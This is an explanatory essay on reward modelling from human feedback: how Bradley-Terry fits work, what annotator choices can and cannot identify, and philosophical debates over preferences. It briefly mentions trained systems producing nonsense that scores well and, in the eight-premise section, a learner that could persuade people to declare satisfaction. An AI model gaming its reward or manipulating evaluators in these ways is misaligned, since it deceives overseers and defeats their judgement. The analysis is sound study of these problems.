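# Reward Modelling from Human Feedback: Do People's Statements Identify the Correct Reward Function?

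## How a reward model is trained from human judgements

Reward modelling trains an AI system towards a goal that nobody has managed to write down as a formula. People judge samples of the system's behaviour, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and the system then trains to behave in ways the network predicts people will judge favourably. Developers use the method mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that by 2023 it had become the main way of fine-tuning the leading models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard.

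The judgements can take many forms, such as a comparison, a rating, a thumbs-up, an instruction or a complaint. A declaration here is anything a person says or clicks to express what is better. Developers who rely on declarations hope that they identify the correct reward, meaning the reward function the system ought to pursue for the people concerned. How reasonable that hope is depends on what the training extracts from an answer.

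A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or course of behaviour. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the system acts, receives the number, and changes its behaviour to make later numbers larger. Games suit this well because they come with a score or a winner, which most useful work lacks. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give the examples of answering emails and running a business, where the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the work done.

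An engineer can try to write the reward by hand anyway. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) consider a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, such as camera pixels and joint angles, and it is unclear which function would measure how well the egg is scrambled. A robot trained on a simple approximation often satisfies it without doing the task well. Standard measures in machine learning have the same problem. Leike and colleagues mention BLEU, an automatic score for translations, which yields degenerate output when a system optimises it directly.

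For some tasks, better engineering would not solve the problem. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both results in *The Nature of Preferences*. A program could check whether a chatbot correctly named the president of the United States, but the only standard for judging the poems is what readers think of them.

Demonstrations are one way round this, since a system can imitate a person who does the task well. But people cannot demonstrate everything (Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and a very non-human shape), and they can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce. A person could in principle score every action directly, but this would take hundreds or thousands of hours per training run. A reward model, a network trained to predict how people would judge an output, lets the system learn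 from a small number of human judgements.

### The three steps

For a language model, training starts from a system that has already learned to predict text and then to imitate example answers written by people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the next steps.

Developers first collect judgements from annotators, people who judge AI outputs for training, usually for pay. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such choices. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that it is good to verify with the latest sources, since political positions change. The person preferred the second answer. The record used for training holds the prompt, the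 two answers and the choice, but not the reason for the choice, which could have been the name, the caveat or the fuller reply.

Second, they fit the reward model. They usually take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which outputs words, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network so that its numbers predict the annotators' choices as well as possible.

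Third, they optimise the system against the reward model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (most often one by the name of proximal policy optimisation) makes high-scoring answers more probable. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$, the system's rule for choosing an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

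The first part is the average predicted reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this step, and $\tau$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty is included because the reward model is reliable only near the kind of text that people judged. Casper and colleagues note that without it, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

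### The Bradley-Terry formula

Fitting a reward model to choices requires some assumption about how a reward turns into a choice. Such an assumption is a response model. There are several, but the standard one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

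The left side is the probability that a person prefers A to B. The right side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, applied to A's reward minus B's. The probability is one half when the rewards are equal, and gets closer to 1 the more A's reward exceeds B's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, which uses the difference between two players' ratings to estimate how often one beats the other.

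Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 75 choose A. Write $d$ for $r(A) - r(B)$ and $\sigma$ for the logistic function. Fitting means finding the $d$ under which those votes are most probable, which is the $d$ that maximises

$$75 \ln \sigma(d) + 25 \ln\left(1 - \sigma(d)\right).$$

The maximum lies where $\sigma(d)$ equals the observed share, 0.75. That gives $e^{d} = 0.75/0.25 = 3$, so $d = \ln 3$, or about 1.10. An even split would have given $d = 0$, and a 90 to 10 split $d = \ln 9$, or about 2.20.

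Because differences add, the fit also predicts votes that nobody has cast. If A leads B by $\ln 3$ and B leads C by $\ln 3$, then A leads C by $\ln 9$, and the formula predicts that 90 people in 100 would choose A over C. Only actual votes can test that prediction. A neural network extends such predictions to answers that no annotator has seen, using features they share with answers that annotators did see. The purpose of a reward model is to generalise in this way, but doing so can also spread an error to many other answers.

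The votes don't fully determine the reward function. Rewards of 101.10 and 100 fit the example exactly as well as 1.10 and 0, because the formula contains only the difference. Liu and colleagues state the general result that pairwise data can identify only reward differences. When both answers in every pair respond to the same prompt, a different constant can even be added for each prompt without changing the fit. This does no harm in the third step, because the system only chooses among answers to the same prompt, and the constant shifts all their rewards equally. But the votes don't establish a zero point. A pair of excellent answers and a pair of dangerous ones can each split the vote 75 to 25, and the fitted difference is 1.10 in both cases. No number of such comparisons would show that the voters wanted neither of the dangerous answers.

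The formula allows for people sometimes choosing the answer with the lower reward, but a more serious gap is that the standard fit treats these mistakes as independent of each other. Independent mistakes average out as the data grow. With 100 votes, the standard error on the estimate of 1.10 is about 0.23, and with 10,000 votes in the same proportions it falls to about 0.023.

Suppose that A is false and that 75 people chose it because it sounded confident. The fit still returns 1.10. Ten thousand judges with the same weakness would make the estimate ten times more precise without bringing it closer to the truth, because the formula has no term for errors that judges share. Casper and colleagues point out that annotators' mistakes are correlated in practice. For example, annotators whose job is to select text that satisfies certain constraints can come to prefer evasive or empty answers.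 They add that a reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is desirable.

Developers cannot check a reward model against the true reward function, because if they had that function they would not need the model. Instead, they usually train a system against the reward model and ask people what they think of the result. This test relies on human approval, as the training did, so if approval was misleading in training, it will probably be misleading in the test as well.

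### Where the method came from

The idea of inferring goals from choices comes from economics, where it is called revealed preference theory. Computer scientists had been training small systems on human ratings and rankings for years before 2017, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the approach up to deep neural networks. Most later work follows their design.

Their annotators watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or say that they could not compare them, in which case the team dropped the pair. Most were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and took three to five seconds per answer. The team asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores partly because people gave comparisons more consistently.

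The team also changed the Bradley-Terry formula slightly, by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random. They did this because people still make occasional errors when one clip is far better, whereas the plain formula's error rate shrinks towards zero. The probability of choosing A becomes $0.9\,\sigma(d) + 0.05$, and the 75 votes out of 100 correspond to a difference of $\ln 3.5$, about 1.25, instead of 1.10. Because the random answers fall evenly on both sides, the correction accounts for inattention but not for a bias that the judges share.

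The games and robot tasks in these experiments already had reward functions, an advantage that chatbot training lacks. The researchers hid these functions from the learner and then used them to grade it. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, and real human answers were 50 to 100% as efficient as perfect synthetic ones. Results were more mixed on Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level on human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

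The researchers also trained behaviours for which no reward function existed. In the best-known example, a one-legged robot learned to do backflips in less than an hour from 900 comparisons, which the researchers judged themselves.

A failure in the same work shows why later pipelines keep collecting fresh judgements. When the reward model for the game Pong learned only from clips collected at the start of training, it sometimes captured only part of the goal. The system then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys.

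The 2017 results are good evidence that a machine can learn a goal from people's comparisons, at least when a stranger given two sentences of instruction can tell within a couple of seconds which clip is better. They are weaker evidence that this works for advice, essays or computer code.

Leike and colleagues turned the technique into a general proposal a year later. They separate learning what to achieve, which is the reward model's part, from learning how to achieve it, which reinforcement learning handles. They also state openly the two assumptions on which the proposal rests. One is that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". In support they observe that most humans manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning has done well on fuzzy concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples. (With cats and dogs,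 of course, there is rarely any doubt that the labels are right.)

The other assumption is that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede exceptions, such as a bare yes-or-no question, where judging the answer is as hard as finding it. But they think the assumption holds again if the system must also explain its answer, since checking an explanation is typically easier than coming up with one.

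The paper aims to learn the "correct" reward function (the quotation marks are in the original) and includes a short argument that one exists. If at least one course of behaviour avoids the problems in question, then a function that rewards only such behaviour is suitable. This shows that a suitable function exists among all possible functions, but it does not show whether anyone's answers would lead a learner to it. For that, the proposal relies on the first assumption. The paper also sets aside the question of whose preferences should count.

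### Kinds of declaration

Comparisons are still the most common form of feedback, but other forms require people to do rather different things. The table draws mainly on the survey by Casper and colleagues.

| Declaration | What the person does | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two outputs | A relative judgement only; says nothing precise about how much better |
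| Ranking | Orders several outputs, or picks the best of them | Keeping several outputs in mind at once |
| Score | Gives a number | A steady private scale; more effort, and sensitive to the order of the examples |
| Graded rating | Picks a step from "very bad" to "very good" | Less effort than a number, but the steps must mean the same thing each time |
| Label | Puts an output in a category, as with a thumbs-up | Little effort, provided that one of the categories fits |
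| Correction | Edits or adjusts the output | The skill to produce something better |
| Language | Gives an instruction, a goal, a criticism or an expression of regret | Finding the words; conveys the most, and is the hardest to turn into a number |

Comparisons are easy for people to make, but they don't record how much better one option is than the other. Casper and colleagues give a small example. Option A is always worth 1 to the evaluator. Option B is worth 10, but the evaluator notices its value only 40% of the time and otherwise takes it to be worth 0. A therefore wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model ranks it higher, although B is worth more on average, even counting only the value the evaluator noticed (4 against 1).

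Richer forms of feedback would help with this in principle. But according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), developers usually reduce graded ratings to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training, which discards the extra detail.

### Where human judgements enter training today

Human feedback no longer dominates the later stages of training as it did in 2023. In the February 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert counts it as one of three methods. The other two are instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Lambert says human feedback now mostly shapes style and subtle preferences.

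Other methods change who gives the judgements or how they are used. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which Liu and colleagues list as an extension of the basic method, a model replaces the annotator and may use a rubric, a written list of criteria. Direct preference optimisation, also in their survey, trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. This second change matters less for correctness than it may seem, because the pairs can be the same ones that would have trained a reward model, with the same mistakes.

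People still take part in the process. Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) describes the model's training and test results. It states that workers on outside data platforms help to improve the company's models through preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour), but it does not quantify the workers' share. It describes the aim of the later training as behaviour that fits the values in Claude's "constitution", a written statement of principles and so itself a kind of declaration. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the model's training text, a phrase that would cover choices by both people and AI judges.

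Human comparisons are also used after training, when the public votes on pairs of answers from competing models to rank the models. Liu and colleagues note that these rankings have the same paired-comparison structure as reward modelling.

Judging from these accounts, automatic checks seem to have taken over much of the work where a right answer exists independently of anyone's opinion, so an annotator who misjudges a sum does less damage than before. People still judge many cases like the goldfish poems, where no outside check can show that the majority chose wrongly, and where it is not obvious that a correct reward existed before anyone was asked.

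## Whether a statement is evidence of the correct reward or defines it

A statement of preference can be read in three ways. Someone who picks one poem about a goldfish over another could be deciding what the system should aim for, reporting a taste they already had, or forming a preference because somebody asked.

On the definition reading, the correct reward is whatever the person declares it to be, so the declaration can't be mistaken, just as someone naming their own boat can't get the name wrong. On the evidence reading, the person already has a reward function, and a declaration is evidence of it that is usually informative but sometimes wrong. On the construction reading, the person starts with only partial preferences, some of which conflict, and somebody has to build a complete reward function out of them.

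In theory, reward modelling treats people's statements as evidence of the correct reward, since the Bradley-Terry formula models choices as fallible signs of rewards that already exist. In practice, it is often closer to treating the statements as the definition of the correct reward, because developers check the result against more human approval, so the majority can never turn out to be wrong.

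### Three cases

In an example from the AI alignment literature, an AI system asks a person what they really want. The person answers "money". The system asks whether they are sure, and the person says yes.

If someone says they want money and the system treats that statement as the definition of the correct reward, it has nothing left to learn about what they want, so it starts maximising money. This would probably end badly, since most people want money for what it brings them.

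If a statement is evidence of the correct reward, what the learner concludes from it depends on the learner's model of how people respond. Suppose the learner begins with a 10% probability that money is all the person wants. It assumes that such a person would always answer "money" and that anyone else would do so a third of the time. The first answer raises the probability to $0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3})$, or 25%. If the learner asks whether the person is sure and treats the "yes" as independent evidence of the same strength, the probability rises to 50%, and three more confirmations raise it to about 96%. But a person who says "money" out of habit will also confirm it out of habit. A learner that takes this into account stays at 25% however often it asks whether they are sure, so it needs to ask a better question to learn more.

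On the construction reading, the better question is what the person would want if money didn't bring what it usually does, for example if they had a great deal of it but couldn't buy anything and everyone despised them. When they said "money", they had in mind a simplified picture of ordinary life, where money brings comfort and some respect. Their preference within that picture is real, but it doesn't extend to cases the picture leaves out.

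On the evidence reading, a careful learner would also ask about such cases, so the example distinguishes these two readings less clearly than it distinguishes both from the definition reading. On the evidence reading, a reward already exists and each follow-up answer brings the learner closer to it. On the other, the learner will sometimes ask a question the person can't yet answer, and how it asks may help determine the answer.

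Suppose an annotator chooses the left-hand answer and later says they misread the question and thought it asked for the worse one. The learner discards the choice on both the evidence reading and the construction reading. On the evidence reading, it may also give less weight to other people's answers to the same question. On the construction reading, it discards the choice because the annotator never expressed a preference between these two answers by clicking.

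If people's declarations define the correct reward, neither the annotator's choice nor the later correction can be mistaken. But in correcting the choice, the annotator says it was mistaken. Letting the latest declaration win would imply that the annotator changed the correct reward by speaking up, and that the system was right to pursue the worse answer until then, whereas the annotator meant that the choice was wrong from the start. It would be better to say that the reward is what people mean to declare, and that a click is evidence of what they mean. I think this works, but it requires the learner to interpret people before it can obey them.

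Regret is a harder case. Someone tells an assistant to accept every invitation, the assistant does so, and after a month the person wishes they had never asked. On the definition reading, the regret is a new instruction that determines what the assistant should do from now on but has no bearing on whether it acted correctly before. On the evidence reading, the learner uses the regret to revise its view of what the person wanted all along, but it must first decide whether the regret is more accurate than the request. The person may judge no better when exhausted in the fourth week than when eager in the first. On the construction reading, the person wants both company and rest, and the learner should ask how they would trade one against the other.

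### What speaks for each reading

The view that people's statements define the correct reward is appealing because people have authority over their own goals. When a diner orders soup, the waiter should bring soup even if he suspects the diner would enjoy the fish more, because the order is an instruction rather than evidence of the diner's tastes.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) applies this idea to annotators. It distinguishes an evidence model, in which annotators give designers reasons to believe something, from an authority model, in which they directly give designers reasons to act, without first supplying evidence that some proposition is true. The paper argues that the authority model often fits better when prompts are open-ended and the cases hard. It holds that annotators must acquire this authority, for instance through consent, rather than having it simply because they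 are annotators, which would be implausible for a lone contractor. Such consent is seldom explicit, but one can sometimes infer it from how the role and its instructions are set up.

This is a good reason to act on what people say, but it doesn't show that their statements define the correct reward. The waiter should bring soup because the diner has the authority to choose it, but the diner might have liked another dinner better and can say afterwards, without contradiction, that soup was a poor choice. The diner also has no authority over other people's dinners, and annotators mostly judge answers that strangers will receive.

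Everyday speech supports the view that a statement is evidence of the correct reward. People say "I thought I wanted that" or "I wasn't paying attention", and these remarks make sense only if there was something to be wrong about. Some mistakes are easy to establish. Energy companies sell exactly the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest, though they would presumably rather pay less.

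The tariff example comes from *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), who criticise the evidence reading. They accept the example because prices rank the tariffs independently of anyone's perceptions, but they see no comparable ranking of an apple and a chocolate bar.

The construction reading depends on the finding that people's values are incomplete. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who must choose between a democratic country where they are at severe risk of poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and the paper cites experiments in which people have such gaps.

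A small improvement to one option breaks a tie, but it can leave a gap in place. Call the two lives A and B, and let A+ be A with a slightly higher income. If A and B were exactly tied, A+ would be better than B. But for most people who find the choice between A and B hard, A+ would not be better than B.

No single-number reward can represent a person who has no preference between A and B and does not rank A+ above B, even though A+ is better than A. Having no preference between A and B would require $r(A) = r(B)$, and the improvement from A to A+ requires $r(A^+) > r(A)$. Then $r(A^+) > r(B)$, so the function ranks A+ above B.

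Reward modelling hides the problem during data collection. If people facing a gap have to choose and do so at random, the votes split evenly and the fitted difference in reward is zero. The model then treats the options as tied, so a trivial bonus to either one would break the tie. Christiano and colleagues dropped the pairs that annotators called incomparable, which removes the gaps from the data.

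### Preferences as the target of alignment

Tan and colleagues object more broadly to the idea that an AI system should aim to satisfy preferences. A preference only orders two options. It leaves out the reasons, which people need to extend their judgements to new cases. Someone who prefers a blunt answer to a reassuring one may care about honesty or may be in a hurry. A system that has recorded only the preference can't determine which answer the same person would want after a bereavement.

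In one proposed model, a person makes a decision in three stages. They evaluate each option by several standards, such as honesty and kindness, weigh the standards against each other as far as the situation allows, and then decide. The weighing can fail, which leaves a gap in the person's preferences, and its result can change with the context. A reward model learns only from the final decision.

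"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" concludes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. This helps when following a person's preferences would be wrong or impossible, for example when the preferences conflict or when an addictive environment has shaped them. But the standards still depend on people's statements about what a good assistant does, and their agreement could either define the right standard or be evidence of it.

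Defenders of preference learning can partly answer the objection by aiming at informed preferences, meaning what a person would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Tan and colleagues accept this answer for changes of mind that come from learning. They doubt that it covers people who deliberately change what they value, for example by practising an art until they appreciate it. Those people's later preferences are different but not better informed, and there is no obvious reason to call either set the true one.

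### The rational agent inside the fallible one

Informed preferences are part of an approach economists call preference purification. When a person's choices are inconsistent, the economist treats some of the choices as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. A learner that tries to subtract known biases from people's answers does much the same thing.

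Infante and colleagues argue that this presupposes a rational agent inside each person, with consistent preferences that ordinary psychology obscures. In an experiment they discuss, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups faced the same possible outcomes, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

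Their main argument is a thought experiment. Joe eats in a cafeteria and tends to take the cake or the fruit, whichever is more prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. The question is whether the position of the cake would still affect his choice.

SuperReasoner knows everything about how cake affects pleasure and fruit affects health. But suppose that this knowledge, together with everything he cares about, doesn't settle which is better overall. He still feels Joe's inclination towards the more prominent item, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning by following it. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to fill the gap with an arbitrary ranking, and there is little sense in which Joe already had that ranking.

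In *On the Econ within*, Hausman (2016) defended a more modest kind of preference purification. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, we can say that fruit serves what matters most to him without assuming that he has an inner agent.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answered in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) by adding details to the story. In their version, Joe also cares about small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror. If he had gone to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he would have regretted the fruit. His regret depends on context as much as his choice did, so it can't show which choice was the mistake. Asking him which situation brings out his true self doesn't help, because his answer may also depend on the situation he is in when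 asked.

This seems right about cake, and it matters for any learner that treats regret as a correction. It is less persuasive about the annotator who misread the question, because they would presumably admit the error in any context.

Another way to keep purification without an inner agent is to define a person's true preferences as those they would have if their attitudes were consistent and otherwise as close as possible to their actual ones. For example, if Joe intends to stay healthy, believes this requires fruit, and believes the choice is up to him, consistency requires him to intend to choose the fruit.

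The trouble is that there can be several equally small repairs. Joe could instead relax his intention to one of staying fairly healthy. The mugs make the point with numbers. Suppose one person gave both valuations, and we want to replace them with a single value $v$ while changing the answers as little as possible. For any $v$ between $3.12 and $7.12, the total change is

$$(v - 3.12) + (7.12 - v) = 4.00.$$

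Every value in the range does equally well. We could choose one by minimising squared changes, which gives $5.12, but that number would come from our choice of method and not from the person.

An economist can also give up the search and take people's choices as defining what is good for them. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes approaches mainly by the assumption economists use to infer what is good for people from their behaviour. They assume either that what is good for a person doesn't vary with context or that the consumer is sovereign.

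### The argument in eight premises

Developers rarely spell out the case for treating declarations as ground truth. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, made a start by listing assumptions that the method inherits from economics, psychology and control theory. Their first is that human preferences and goals exist, and their second that all of them can be quantified and measured. The full argument needs more than that:

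1. A correct reward exists for people to report.
2. People's words and behaviour can identify it.
3. The person has a stable preference on the question.
4. The answer arises from that preference in the way the learner assumes.
5. The answer tracks what matters about the options and not their surface features.
6. The person saw what the system did and what came of it.
7. The learner did not shape the answer.
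8. Many people's answers combine into one function.

If all eight hold, a learner with enough declarations will find the correct reward. If any one fails, the learner may still get close, but the declarations no longer guarantee that it will find the correct reward.

Premise 1 could hold even if premise 2 fails, because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goals and biases. Premise 3 is a separate claim about the particular question and person, and whether it holds can noticeably affect the results. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

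If people's statements define the correct reward, premises 1 to 6 become trivial or irrelevant, but premise 7 becomes much more important. A learner that could persuade people to say they are satisfied would make its own behaviour correct. Premise 8 is no easier to satisfy, because two people who disagree would define two different rewards.

### Whether a correct reward exists beforehand

Premise 1 can be read as a weaker or a stronger claim. The weaker claim, which Leike and colleagues argue for, is that some suitable reward function exists. This is probably true, but it doesn't imply that there is anything for people's statements to report. The argument depends on the stronger claim that a person's own values already determine which outcomes are better, including outcomes nobody has asked them about.

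The stronger claim is plausible for many narrow tasks. Tan and colleagues reject preferences as a general target, but they accept a single-number reward for buying groceries, planning a trip or solving mathematics homework, where people readily trade cost against quality or correctness against length. They add that most comparisons in reward modelling are of this kind, since annotators judge how well an answer follows an instruction, not how good it is for someone's life. Even the goldfish poems, which Lambert uses to show preference taking the place of correctness, partly fit the premise. Even if there is no fact about which poem is better, there is often a fact about which one a given reader enjoyed more.

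The claim is much weaker for an assistant that helps someone with their work, family and money over several years. Such an assistant will face choices like the one between the two countries, and the person's values may change.

One reply is that people with gaps in their preferences are irrational, so a good learner should fill the gaps for them. The usual argument for this is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone worse off by their own standards. Take the person with no preference between A and B, or between A+ and B. They swap A+ for B, since they don't prefer A+ to B, and then swap B for A, ending up with A when they could have kept A+. But they can avoid this loss by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down, a rule Tan and colleagues take from recent work in decision theory. Under this rule, they refuse A because they have already given up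 A+. They lose nothing and still have no ranking of A and B, so rationality doesn't seem to require one.

Premise 1 therefore holds for many of the narrow questions annotators answer, but there is no good reason to assume it holds for everything a general assistant does. Developers could not find out which situation they are in by collecting more votes of the usual kind. If 100 people split evenly between A and B, the fitted difference is zero whether they all consider the two equal, all find them impossible to compare, or each strongly prefer one. To tell these cases apart, developers would have to keep the "can't compare" answers, ask the same people again with a slightly improved A, and record how strongly each person feels.

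## Why behaviour and words do not fix a reward function by themselves

Suppose premise 1 is true of a commuter called Nora, so she has a reward function that already determines what is better for her. Every morning at the station she eats a doughnut and says "I shouldn't". Most people who watched her for a week would conclude that she enjoys doughnuts, cares about her health and has trouble resisting. Premise 2 is that a learner could reach such a conclusion from her words and behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it could not, however long it watched, unless it was first given information that it cannot get by watching.

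The argument is about inverse reinforcement learning, which means trying to infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. It also applies to people's statements, because speaking and clicking are behaviour too.

### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$, a rule for what the person does in every situation, so $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all the person's intelligence, bad habits and biases.

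A model of Nora needs only two situations. At the stall, she can eat or walk on, and afterwards she can say "I shouldn't" or keep quiet. Her policy is to eat and then say "I shouldn't".

To make the learner's task easier, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the learner is given Nora's whole policy $\pi$, including what she would do in situations that never come up. It can then predict her perfectly, and watching her would add nothing. It still has to split the policy into a planner $p$ and a reward $R$, and any pair with $p(R) = \pi$ is compatible with everything she does.

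The first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof uses a planner that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. If Nora has this planner, she eats a doughnut whether she loves doughnuts, hates them, or cares only about stamps. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that produces $\pi$ for at least one reward remains possible.

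This ambiguity is worse than that of an added constant, which is harmless, or the doubt that comes from limited observation. Someone who always takes the train may like trains or may not have a car. Watching the person in enough different circumstances can resolve that doubt if the person always chooses optimally. If the person may be making mistakes, watching them in more circumstances may not help. Here it would add nothing, because the learner already knows what Nora would do in every circumstance.

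### Three explanations that fit anybody

Armstrong and Mindermann go on to construct three explanations that fit any person whatever, which they call degenerate.

One combines the indifferent planner from the proof with a reward of zero for everything. Nora wants nothing and simply does what she does.

Another uses a greedy planner, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever Nora does and 0 to everything else. Eating therefore scores higher than walking on, and speaking scores higher than silence, so she eats and speaks.

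The last uses an anti-greedy planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, and reverses the sign of the greedy planner's reward function. Eating therefore scores −1 and walking on scores 0. Nora both eats and says "I shouldn't" because she always does the worst thing available.

Her sentence can't help the learner choose between these explanations, because saying it is one more action in her policy. If she adds "I really mean it", the indifferent planner produces that remark too, the reward paired with the greedy planner assigns it 1, and the reward paired with the anti-greedy planner assigns it −1.

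The same trick works on the sensible explanation. If we reverse the sign of Nora's reward and have her planner act on the opposite of whatever reward it receives, the two reversals cancel and she behaves exactly as before. The explanations differ only in what an assistant would do if it adopted the reward as its own goal.

| Explanation | What Nora wants | What an assistant with this goal would do |
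|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Nothing | Anything, since no action is better than another |
| Greedy planner | To eat the doughnut and say "I shouldn't" | Keep her mornings exactly as they are |
| Anti-greedy planner | To do neither | Keep her from the doughnut, and from everything else she does |
| Weak-willed planner | Good health and some pleasure | Help her resist |
| The weak-willed explanation with both signs reversed | Bad health and no pleasure | Make her ill |

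Armstrong and Mindermann measure how bad a wrong guess could be by its regret, which is the reward the best course of action would have earned minus the reward the actual course earns. They use a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved for systems with a corrupted reward signal. It shows that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

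A single decision shows where the half comes from. The assistant can fetch Nora a doughnut or throw it away, and each action could be worth anything from −1 to 1 to her. Regret is largest, at 2, when the assistant takes an action worth −1 and the other was worth 1. Always fetching the doughnut risks a regret of 2, and so does always throwing it away. If the assistant fetches it with probability $q$, its worst-case regret is $2\max(q, 1-q)$. This is lowest at $q = 1/2$, where it equals 1, half the largest possible regret.

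The bound is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that an assistant would usually do this badly. But Nora's behaviour doesn't rule out the worst case, because it is consistent with every reward function.

### Preferring the simpler explanation

Infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simple ones. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* (2017), Armstrong recalls that he initially thought this preference might also help identify a reward function.

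Kolmogorov complexity, the standard measure, is the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing. Adding the instruction "apply the planner to the reward" to the shortest program for any compatible pair gives a program for the policy. Adding another short instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever this policy does and 0 to everything else", gives a program for a degenerate pair. If the original program is a million bits long and the extra instructions take 200 bits, the degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. Degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest. Reversing both signs also takes only a short instruction, so the sensible explanation and its opposite are about equally complex.

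Program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of Nora is written as "0". Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the extra instructions be short. This requirement seems mild, although they leave the cutoff to intuition.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones and give three arguments for this, but nothing above shows that it is true.

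Their main argument is that a sensible explanation contains a great deal of information about mistakes, because it implies how far Nora falls short of her own aims in every situation, such as after a bad night or when a colleague is buying. Their example is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's valuations up or down. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The greedy and anti-greedy explanations need no such detail, because the first implies that Nora never errs and the second that she errs by the same amount at every step.

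They also argue that even someone who knew the whole policy would have to make many further judgements to identify the mistakes, and that people make these judgements differently. One study they cite found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People have also searched for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without agreeing on one.

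Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that much the same result holds if slow programs count as more complex. A learner that minimised only the reward's complexity could settle on the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero. If it minimised only the planner's complexity, it could settle on the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures of them. The learner could model Nora as indifferent on some days and greedy on others, in whatever proportion makes the two complexities match.

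### Assumptions that watching cannot supply

A learner needs something besides observation and simplicity to select a planner-reward pair. Armstrong calls this a normative assumption. In *Normative assumptions* (2017), he defines it as an assumption that distinguishes between planner-reward pairs with the same policy. Since such pairs predict the same behaviour, no observation of the person can confirm or refute the assumption. The Bradley-Terry formula is a normative assumption when a learner treats it as a rule for how people's rewards produce their choices.

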